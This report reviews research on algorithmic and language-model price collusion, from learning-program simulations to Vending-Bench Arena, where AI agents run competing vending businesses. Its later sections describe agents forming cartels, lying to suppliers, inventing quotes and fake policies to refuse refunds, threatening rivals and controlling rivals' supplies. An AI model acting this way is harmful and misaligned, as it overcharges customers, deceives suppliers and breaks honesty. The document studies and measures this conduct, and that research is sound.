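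A program can avoid the mistake by working out, after each period, what every other price would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs that do this overprice much less. But the calculation requires knowing how customers respond to prices, and few small shops know that.

Ordinary sales records can mislead a shop in the same way. If two shops in the standard market both raise their price from 1.47 to 1.93 in the same week, each loses 23% of its sales, while a shop that makes the same increase alone loses 73%. An agent that looks only at its own records after a joint rise would conclude that its customers don't much mind higher prices.

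### High prices with neither threats nor mistakes

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high even when sellers neither fear punishment nor miss a chance to earn more. Both sides of this dispute had assumed that one of these was necessary. The result concerns programs that have no regret, in a technical sense.

A seller's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given what its rivals charged. A program is no-regret if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero, whatever its rivals do. Swap regret is a stricter measure. If a shop charged $3 on some days and $4 on others, regret compares its profit with what it would have earned from one fixed price on all days. Swap regret also compares its profit with what it would have earned by charging, say, $3.50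 on all the $4 days and still charging $3 on the other days.

When both sellers use programs whose swap regret approaches zero, prices fall to the competitive level. Some researchers have therefore proposed defining competitive behaviour as low swap regret. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a regulator could use data to check whether swap regret is low.

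Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens when only one seller uses such a program. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to supply, and the customer will pay up to $1 and buys from the cheaper seller. The competitive price is close to zero. Seller A uses a no-regret program. Seller B ignores A and picks a price at random each day, with every price from zero to $1 equally likely.

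If A charges p dollars, B is more expensive with probability 1 − p, so A earns p × (1 − p) on average. A's average profit is highest at a price of 50 cents, and a no-regret program ends up charging about that nearly all the time, earning 25 cents on average. B makes the sale on the half of days when its price is below 50 cents, and earns 12.5 cents on average. The customer pays an average of 37.5 cents for something that would cost almost nothing under competition.

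B can do better still by choosing its odds more carefully. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found, in numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices, that B's best lottery leads to an average price of about 74 cents, with each seller earning about 37 cents. With 100 possible prices, A then earns the same from any price between 36 and 98 cents, so it has nothing to gain by cutting its price. B cannot be threatening A, since it never reacts to what A charges. If A's swap regret also vanishes, neither seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other program.

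The theorem itself covers any pricing rule that earns B at least as much as random pricing would, but it guarantees B only about 1% of the monopoly profit. It also assumes two sellers and a customer who always buys. Even so, it exposes a weakness in the proposed test of competitive behaviour, because a regulator who examined only A's program would find nothing wrong. If both shops use well-behaved learning programs, they earn almost nothing, so either owner has a reason to switch to a lottery, which would earn more.

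### Most standard programs do compete, eventually

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, contains the broadest recent comparison. They paired each of seven standard learning programs with every other program and with a copy of itself, in a market with identical goods. They ran each of the 28 pairings ten times for ten million periods. On their price scale, 0 is cost and 1 is the highest price allowed.

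Of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB (upper confidence bound), 20 ended at competitive prices. The exception, which ended at 0.46, paired PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, with a program that predicts its rival's next price from past ones. UCB adds a bonus to its estimate for each price it has rarely tried, then charges the price with the highest total. Five of its seven pairings ended at competitive prices, but two copies of UCB ended at 0.93, close to the price ceiling. UCB does not randomise, so the two copies may well have experimented in step, like the shops in the example above.

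This benchmark did not test Q-learning, so it does not overturn the 2020 result. It does suggest that standard programs rarely reach high prices when goods are identical, and that the risk to customers is greatest when competing shops run the same program. PPO is also designed to maximise long-run profit, yet its prices were competitive in five of its seven pairings, so pursuing long-run profit is not enough to produce high prices.

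### What a small shop would see

The programs in these experiments need far more time than a shop has, whether they end up with high or low prices. The fastest pairs in Bichler and colleagues' benchmark were those in which both programs used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. The following table converts the number of periods into calendar time for a shop that is always open.

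| | Periods to settle | Repricing daily | Repricing hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs use rivals' prices | up to 10,000 | 27 years | 14 months |
| One program does | 50,000 (median) | 137 years | 6 years |
| Neither does | 600,000 (median) | 1,600 years | 68 years |
| Q-learning, 2020 experiment | 850,000 (average) | 2,300 years | 97 years |

Andon Labs' businesses ran for 77 hours, so changing prices every hour would have given them 77 periods. A real shop's results are also noisier than those in the basic simulations. A café with ten purchases a day can hardly tell whether its price or the weather caused a slow Tuesday.

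Den Boer and colleagues make the same objection in terms of the sellers' goal, discounted profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to its total discounted profit. In those first 165 periods, the Q-learning programs were still choosing almost every price at random. Random choices from the 2020 price list average 1.70 and earn each seller 0.28, a collusion index of about 0.5 without any learning, because most prices on the list are above the competitive one. With a list spread evenly around the competitive price, random pricing would earn only 0.17, less than under competition. So for a new shop with software like this, the range of prices the owner allows affects customers more than anything the program learns.

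A supplier could train the software in simulation before selling it. Calvano and colleagues tested a version of this in 2020 by pairing each trained program with a new rival. The collusion index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20 because each original pair had found its own way of coordinating. It then rose quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original 850,000 hours, though a tenth of that is still almost ten years. Newer methods may be much quicker. In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick on a different kind of learning program that colluded far sooner than Q-learning.

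In the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether programs that learn to collude by themselves are a threat. They note that the simulated sellers use the same program, settings and price list and start at the same moment, and argue that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. That argument seems less convincing for small AI-run businesses, because shops that rent their software from one supplier could share a program, its settings and even a price list without agreeing on anything, though they would probably start at different times.

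Language models do not have to learn pricing from scratch. The patient pairs in Keppo and colleagues' experiment settled on high prices after about 195 rounds, equivalent to just over six months of daily repricing.

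## What do language-model sellers do when told to maximise profit?

When researchers tell language models to maximise long-run profit, the models usually charge more than the competitive price, often within a few dozen periods. The difference depends on the model, the wording of its prompt and the market data it receives. Some of these prices look like tacit collusion, while others are so high that they hurt sellers as well as buyers.

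### Two versions of one prompt

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment with GPT-4 in the standard market with two sellers. In each of 300 periods, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, and up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote plans and insights that it received back in the next period. The agents had no information about how customers respond to prices or whether their rival was a program, and they could not send each other messages.

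Both versions of the prompt made long-run profit the agent's top priority. In the "profit prompt", the researchers added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting prompt", they instead added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times.

Pairs with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. Pairs with the profit prompt charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to the monopoly profit. Agents with the profit prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting prompt gave the agents no new information. It may have only drawn their attention to undercutting.

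When Fish and colleagues gave each seller a different prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less than the other and earned more. An owner who writes a prompt like either of these has not asked for collusion and may not suspect it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether such a prompt would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

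### Fear of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans. Of about 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote 60% of the 221, although they wrote slightly less than half of all the sentences.

The researchers then went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a warning about price wars, and let it choose its price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the agents charged 0.039 more on average, or roughly 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

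This is good evidence that the agents act on their written plans, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars caused the original high prices, since so few plans mentioned them. Fish and colleagues point out that the warning raised prices by 0.058 under the undercutting prompt but by only 0.020 under the profit prompt, which suggests that agents with the profit prompt were already cautious without writing it down.

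The retaliation that the agents feared was mild. In the later periods of the profit-prompt runs, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller was followed by a cut of only about 0.01 by the other in the next period. The estimates imply that a rival would eventually match about a fifth of a lasting cut. If both sellers charged 1.93 and one permanently cut its price to 1.73, its rival would gradually drop to about 1.89, and the seller that made the first cut would earn 0.39 per period instead of 0.34. A large cut might provoke a stronger response than these averages suggest, but if not, the agents were avoiding a cut that would have raised their profits.

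### What the seller sees

Bichler and colleagues tested language models in the same market where their older learning programs had mostly ended at competitive prices. Goods in this market are identical, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. If the currency is dollars, each unit costs 10 cents to supply, and 1,000 customers will pay up to 36 cents. With two sellers, competitive prices lie between 10 and about 13 cents. The researchers set up one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, in two main ways.

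Each period, a "full-history seller" reads the raw record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices, and names one price. A "summary seller" decides only every 25 or 50 periods. It reads a table of how its own past prices performed, but not its rival's prices, and gives a probability for each of 21 prices. A program then uses those probabilities to draw a price each period. Summary sellers need far fewer calls to the model, which could appeal to a business like Andon Market, where computing cost more than the shop took in.

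Two full-history sellers left customers with 15% of the gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 32 cents. Two summary sellers left them with 95%, which corresponds to about 11 cents. So the same model can produce nearly monopolistic or nearly competitive prices.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the standard two-seller market. Sellers that assigned probabilities to a range of prices but still read the full history charged about the monopoly price, so using a range did not explain the lower prices. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, as did replacing the raw record with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. Sellers with all the features of a summary seller set prices only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

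The sellers' notes fit this explanation. Sellers that saw raw records and rival prices wrote about their rival in 96–99% of their notes, compared with 3–6% for those that saw only summaries of their own results. A seller that knows only that its high prices failed to sell will tend to lower them. A seller that can also see its rival's price history can consider how the rival would respond to a cut.

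A full-history seller can even raise prices with a rival that has no strategy. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a seller that simply raises its price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a period without sales. From the third period on, the language model matched this rival's price. The two split the customers, so the rival made sales every period and kept raising its price. By period 21 both were charging the maximum of 36 cents, and they stayed there.

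Better-informed rivals were harder to lead to high prices. One learning program used the language model's price to work out what every other price it could have charged would have earned. It kept its own price a step or two below the language model's and took 71% of the profit. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

### Anchor and harvest

One seller can keep prices in a market high while another takes most of the profit. In this pattern, which Bichler and colleagues call "anchor-and-harvest", the anchor holds a high price or keeps returning to it, and the harvester charges slightly less and wins the customers.

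In the clearest example, the anchor was a full-history seller. The harvester read summaries and gave probabilities, but made a new decision every period and could see the anchor's price. After about 45 periods of low, unstable prices, both sellers raised their prices to the top of the range. In the last 100 periods, the anchor always charged 36 cents. The harvester matched that price in two-thirds of those periods, and each seller earned $130 per period. In the other third, the harvester charged 34.7 cents, took all 1,000 customers and earned $247 per period, while the anchor earned nothing.

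The harvester ended up with 66% of the profit, but the anchor still earned about $87 per period on average. It would have earned $13 if it had started a price war that brought both prices down to 12.6 cents, so its owner was better off tolerating some undercutting. Customers paid almost the full monopoly price.

When the researchers hid the anchor's price from the harvester, prices began to move in cycles:

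1. The anchor charges a price near the ceiling.
2. The harvester notices that it keeps selling and gradually raises its own price, staying below the anchor.
3. The anchor briefly drops below the harvester to win customers back.
4. The anchor returns to its high price, and the harvester follows it up again.

The average price fell to 26 cents, still more than twice the cost, and the harvester earned 71% of the profit in the last 100 periods. Hiding prices had helped customers much more when both sellers used the same summaries. A platform that hid rivals' prices might therefore benefit less than the tests with identical sellers suggest.

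Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices either. Three full-history sellers averaged 26 cents at the end of their run, and four charged the full 36 cents from period 74 onwards. Three-seller markets that combined full-history sellers with the harvesters described above ended at 11 to 12 cents. Each of these mixed and larger markets was run only once, so it is unclear how common each outcome is.

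### With and without a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each maximising its own profit and paying the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they formed a cartel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

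When the agents had no direct way to communicate, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price, around cost, when they compete fully. Anthropic gives no price levels for these markets, so it is unclear how much the matching cost customers.

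Letting sellers message each other privately does not always raise their profits. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) covers markets in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place when two offers meet. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but often made less profit in the sessions where they colluded more. When that happens, customers pay more without any gain to the sellers' owners.

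High prices can also outlast whatever caused them. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), five sellers in a double auction could chat with each other, and a chief executive pressed them to raise margins. All five asked the same price. The researchers then removed the pressure and, in one version, also wiped the sellers' memories and chat. The price did not change in the remaining ten rounds. The sellers without memories matched the price they found in the public record of past trades.

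In Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment, replacing a seller disrupted collusion by pushing prices even higher. Both sellers had settled near the monopoly price in three of five markets. After the researchers replaced one of them with a new agent, both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 periods, because the new agents opened near the price ceiling in their prompts. AI-run newcomers may therefore not charge low prices at first, although the standard argument that entry protects customers depends on newcomers doing so.

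### Four vendors, eleven markets

Real shops on one street may well use models from different vendors. Lee tested such a mix in the standard four-seller market with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each was its vendor's cheapest model, and Lee set it to the lowest available reasoning level. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and passed a short plan and insight on to its next decision.

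Lee ran each of eleven market compositions 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods. On the customer scale, 1 is what customers gain at the competitive price and 0 is what they gain at the monopoly price. Lee counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 periods.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs | Customer scale |
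|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | −0.19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | 0.76 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | −0.01 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 0.32 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | 0.69 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | 0.85 |
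| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 1 of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | 0.94 |

Claude sellers captured 79% of the gain from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it, but they were not competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and in two runs prices fell below cost. Their plans contained only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, with no profit calculations. Both customers and owners in the GPT markets were worse off than under a monopoly.

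Four of the Gemini runs went wrong in a similar way. All four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed at that price, which they called a stable cooperative equilibrium. Each earned about 0.03 per period. If one seller alone had cut its price to 1.80, it would have earned about 0.54 in that period, sixteen times as much. A high price may therefore be stable only because no seller has checked whether a lower one would earn more.

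Mixing vendors did not reliably lower the collusion index. It averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude together scored higher than either did alone, and adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73. But markets that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT scored below the average of the two models' single-model markets.

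Lee attributes this to each model's opening price and to when it stops reacting to undercuts. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In the first 30 periods, both cut their prices after about half of all new undercuts, so prices fell. After that, they reacted to only about one in five, so prices tended to stay where they were. Prices in markets with two Gemini sellers started higher and usually settled higher.

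Claude's opening price is the midpoint of the permitted range, 0 to 5. Lee did not vary the range, but a lower ceiling might have lowered both the opening and final prices. The new agents in *Sticky Collusion* opened near their ceiling, which gives this idea some support.

The market with one seller from each vendor was the best for customers, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. This is also the most reliable of the mixing results, because the drop in price was almost the same in both batches of ten runs. None of the seven mixing effects passes Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons, though the four-vendor result passes a second test.

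GPT sellers also made markets unstable. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of 120 runs without them. Two GPT sellers were enough to destabilise even Gemini's prices, because the GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' and the rivals responded to each change.

Fish and colleagues showed that a warning about price wars can raise the prices a model sets. But how often different models mention price wars seems to be a poor guide to which will charge more. In Lee's data, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its plans and insights and Claude in only 4%, yet Claude's own markets were much more collusive.

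### Why the price leader earned less

In the mixed markets, the model that raised prices most did not profit most. DeepSeek earned more than Claude when they competed, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT.

In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, for example, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each DeepSeek seller 25.0% of customers and each Gemini seller 19.6%. Each DeepSeek seller earns 0.06 less on each sale but gets 27% more customers, so it earns 0.197 per period, compared with 0.167 for each Gemini seller. Gemini could have raised its profit to about 0.178 by matching DeepSeek's price, if DeepSeek did not cut again. But Gemini rarely responded once the market had settled, so the gap persisted.

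Economists call this pattern price leadership when it occurs in human markets. The leader charges a high price and loses some customers, while the followers sell more at a price that is almost as high. Deshpande and Jacobson, whose study is described below, found something similar with a small firm among larger ones.

Gemini's owners still earned about twice the competitive profit of 0.0815, so they had little reason to be dissatisfied. But an owner comparing the two models would probably switch to DeepSeek, and if every owner switched, the index could fall from 0.73 to 0.24, its level in an all-DeepSeek market. Competition between owners to pick the most profitable model might therefore help customers. Lee did not test markets where three sellers use one model and the fourth uses another, so it is unclear whether the last Gemini owner would also gain by switching.

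### Dividing up the products

Sellers can also avoid competition by selling different things. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with two firms and two products. The firms competed by choosing how much of each product to make, which economists call Cournot competition. Each product's price started at 100 and fell by 0.5 for every unit of it that the two firms made. In the main version, one firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

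The following benchmarks come from solving that model.

| | Both firms make both products | Each makes only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63 | 70 |
| Units of each product | 73 | 60 |
| Profit per firm, per round | 1,444 | 1,800 |

In a typical run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely between themselves without exchanging any messages. Customers' gains fell to 73% of the competitive level, which implies a price of about 69. Once a firm had left a product to its rival, it never came back. Coming back would have raised its profit by about 200 for one round, but a return to full competition would then have lowered its profit by 356 in every later round. The threshold formula for grim triggers implies that staying out is more profitable for any firm with a discount factor above 0.36.

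Some specialisation makes sense without collusion, because each firm concentrates on what it makes more cheaply. But when the firms fully divide the market, customers lose 889 per round and the firms gain only 711, so the cost savings do not make up for the lost output. The firms also divided the market when their costs were 49 and 50, even though specialising would save almost nothing. The equivalent for small shops would be a café that stops selling bread because the bakery next door sells it, while the bakery stops selling coffee. Customers could lose out even if neither shop charged a suspicious price.

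Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, also let firms choose quantities and invest in lowering their costs. With two GPT-4 firms, average prices were mostly between 10% and 80% above the competitive level. In three runs with five firms of different sizes, they were 12–32% above it. The four larger firms restricted their output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than it would have under competition and made more than twice its competitive profit. A small firm can gain by producing more because its extra output barely lowers the price.

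### Better models and bigger markets

Lee's ranking applies to four cheap models and one prompt, and new versions could change it within months. More reasoning does not seem to remove the problem. Fish and colleagues repeated their profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.43. The index would have been about 0.9 if both sellers had charged 1.79 in every run, so in some runs the sellers probably priced above the level that maximises joint profit or charged quite different prices from each other.

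Bichler and colleagues also tried a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in a market where one seller read the full history and the other read a summary. Without reasoning, both charged about 36 cents and shared the profit equally. With reasoning, the market price was still 34 cents, but the seller with the full history took 96% of the profit. These were single runs, but they suggest that better reasoning may help one owner take profit from another without helping customers.

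Demand in all these price-setting tests is much more predictable than in a real shop. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and still found high prices, but the changes moved the competitive and monopoly prices by less than 0.1%. A real café owner could not tell from a few days' sales whether a six-cent price cut had worked. This uncertainty might make undercutting less attractive, or it might stop sellers from noticing each other's cuts.

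Most of these markets have between two and five sellers, and Anthropic's largest has eight. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell as the number of sellers rose from three to five, but four of Bichler and colleagues' full-history sellers held the maximum price. No published experiment seems to compare the posted prices of more than ten language-model sellers with a competitive benchmark. *Market-Bench* (2026) has 20 agents, but they trade for only six time steps. Its main finding is that a few of them accumulated money while most struggled to break even.

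The closest test with more than ten sellers is a double auction in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a 1962 experiment with eleven model buyers and eleven model sellers. At the competitive price of $2.00, there are six trades per round. By the fifth round, people in the original experiment were trading at an average of $2.03. Markets of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents were at $2.24 and achieved 72% of the possible gains from trade, while GPT-5.4 markets were at $1.82 and achieved 67%. The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers one cent at a time and never closed the gap between bids and asks. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did best, with an average price of $2.13 and 91% of the possible gains.

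Struski and colleagues argue that if language models fail to reach the competitive price even in this kind of market, high prices elsewhere are harder to interpret as collusion, because the models may be failing to find the competitive price there too. Deshpande and Jacobson have evidence against that explanation for GPT-4, which found its own competitive quantity in all three runs when its rival always produced the competitive quantity. Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers fit the explanation better, since they usually drifted to prices so high that their owners earned less than they would have under competition.

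## What happens when agents run whole businesses side by side?

When language models run competing businesses and can email each other, some form cartels, but members often break the deal soon afterwards. Some also lie to suppliers and refuse refunds. Most of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which agents must find suppliers, keep a machine stocked, set prices and answer complaints. Each round has only a few runs, and the agents often realise that the customers aren't real.

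The Arena grew out of a game for a single agent, and early models had trouble staying in business. In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived and failed to stock the vending machine. It then looked for a support team that did not exist and, after about 18 simulated days, announced that the business was closing.

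*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the Arena, where usually four agents each run a machine at the same location and sell to the same customers for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes out of business if it fails to pay for ten days in a row. It buys stock from suppliers, sets its own prices, and can see its rivals' prices and stock. It can also send rivals money, goods or private emails. The agent with the most money at the end of the year wins.

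The prompt tells each agent to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" over the year. Li and colleagues searched 52 archived prompts and found no instruction for or against deception or collusion. An agent could still read "whatever it takes" as permission to deceive or collude, and milder wording might make it behave better. But owners of real businesses write similar instructions, as Bottleneck Labs did with its phone app.

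### The rounds of 2026

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel. According to Claude World, a fan site, the rivals were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the agreed prices were $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In an email reprinted by Li and colleagues, Opus 4.6, writing as Charlie Downs, told the Gemini agent that several operators were already discussing prices "to keep margins healthy for everyone", and offered to share supplier contacts. Opus 4.6 also got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from no one else. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it.

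OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in April while treating customers much better. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also invented quotes when bargaining with suppliers, but GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Petersson called GPT-5.5 "basically clean" and said it won by charging less, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. However, GPT-5.5 also joined price cartels in that round, which shows that an agent can be honest in its dealings with customers and still help to overcharge them.

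Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their other deceptive behavior. In one run it agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. It lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but apparently not because it was more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of a Coke well above its rivals' even after sales had stopped.

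Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier pattern in June. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, but this time GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to form cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Fable 5 calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and, later in the same run, considering an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

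In the July round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that no one sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

A one-cent price cut is tempting because it can win every customer. Suppose 300 customers a day always buy the cheapest drink, and each bottle costs the seller $1.50. With three sellers at $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and earns $65 a day. A seller that drops to $2.14 sells all 300 and earns $192, if its machine holds enough stock. If the price then falls to $1.60, each seller earns only $10 a day. The cut gains $127 once and loses $55 on each day of the price war, so it is profitable only if the war lasts no more than two days or the others are slow to react. Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell it for a week, during which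 both of K3's rivals undercut it.

Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that round, Sol broke two and K3 broke one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site. These counts are a poor measure of harm to customers, because customers pay less when a cartel member breaks its agreement with the others. The people buying drinks could be worse off if all four agents always kept their agreements with each other.

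### Controlling a rival's supplies

Several Claude models found another way to raise a rival's prices, which was to become its supplier. Mythos Preview became a competitor's wholesaler and could then dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 planned to do the same, writing of "locking him into a dependent relationship". Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to, and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

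Buying in bulk for several shops can help customers by lowering everyone's costs, but the condition on retail prices removes that benefit. The condition may also be easier to enforce than a cartel agreement. A wholesaler can punish a shop that undercuts by stopping its discount, which raises that shop's costs the next day, whereas a cartel member has to start a price war and lose money itself. The discount factors calculated in earlier sections for holding a high price do not apply here, so the arrangement could work even among sellers with fairly short horizons.

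### Does misconduct pay?

The Arena results do not show that dishonest agents earn more. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and beat Opus 4.7, which paid none. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its round and finished last. The main example of a dishonest agent doing well is Opus 5, which fabricated bids from competing suppliers and ignored refund requests while setting a Vending-Bench record, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

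Refunds also cost little compared with the other things that decide a round. At $3.50 each, 200 refunds cost $700. Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, which could easily save more than that on a year's stock. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent outside a cartel may also gain when the cartel's members charge more. That could have helped GPT-5.5 in June.

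Li and colleagues also found no such pattern across 12 models. They ranked the models by profit in the solo game and compared that ranking with how often each model sent false, manipulative, threatening or collusive emails. The correlation was −0.07, which is close to zero.

Competition reduced profits. The 12 models made an average of $1,447 in the Arena, compared with $3,076 alone, and profits fell most for the strongest models. Part of the fall may come from lower prices, which would be good for customers, and part from sharing those customers with three other machines.

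### What the agents wrote to each other

Li and colleagues studied 2,583 emails between rivals across 20 Arena runs and 13 models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify each email and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. About 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, which here means they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Such emails appeared in every run. Petersson, one of the paper's authors, is from Andon Labs.

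The rate is uncertain. In a test on 50 emails that one of the researchers had labelled, the classifier missed three of the seven misaligned ones and wrongly flagged one of the other 43. Classifiers from Google and OpenAI gave similar overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.

Almost two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims. About a fifth involved collusion, which is roughly 70 emails in 20 simulated years of trading, but a single accepted proposal can set prices for months.

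It is hard to tell how many of the false claims were lies. In 137 cases an agent made a false statement about a payment, and in 73% of those it had checked its bank records within the previous simulated day. But the researchers had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and none showed an intention to deceive, compared with 33 of 87 summaries for other kinds of misaligned email. The summaries leave out part of the reasoning, so they may miss some intentions. Still, the cartels look more deliberate than the false statements, many of which could be bookkeeping errors.

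Bad bookkeeping would also harm a local market. If an AI-run café wrongly tells a baker that it has paid its bill, the baker goes unpaid whether the café lied or made a bookkeeping error.

An agent's emails also tended to match the ones it had received. If a rival had sent at least one misaligned email among its last five, the odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. The pattern held when the researchers compared each agent only with itself. They do not claim that receiving misaligned emails caused the misaligned replies, but if it did, one dishonest shop could make others less honest too.

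Agents that were low on stock also sent more misaligned emails (1.58 times the odds), but this result weakened when other models classified the emails. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, although few emails could be used to test this. The odds of misalignment fell by about 10% for every 30 days of the simulation, whereas backward induction suggests they would rise as a game with a fixed end nears its finish.

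Petersson has said that Claude models love price cartels. But in the email data, the share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, and it varied much more among each company's own models than between companies. An owner can therefore predict little about how a particular version will behave from knowing its vendor.

### Work that profit does not measure

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied 20 models with Andon Labs, some running a machine alone and others in markets of four. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes agents that refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation or citing company policies that did not exist. Three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this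 a "declaration of war". Li and colleagues note that Soltes and Jung's work uses the same Arena data as theirs and gives examples rather than rates, so it does not independently confirm how common such conduct is.

Soltes and Jung report that agents paid for the computing they used as well as the $2 daily fee, so thinking cost them money. The agents' reasoning logs show that they at first weighed each refund request but later dismissed most of them outright, often without reading the details.

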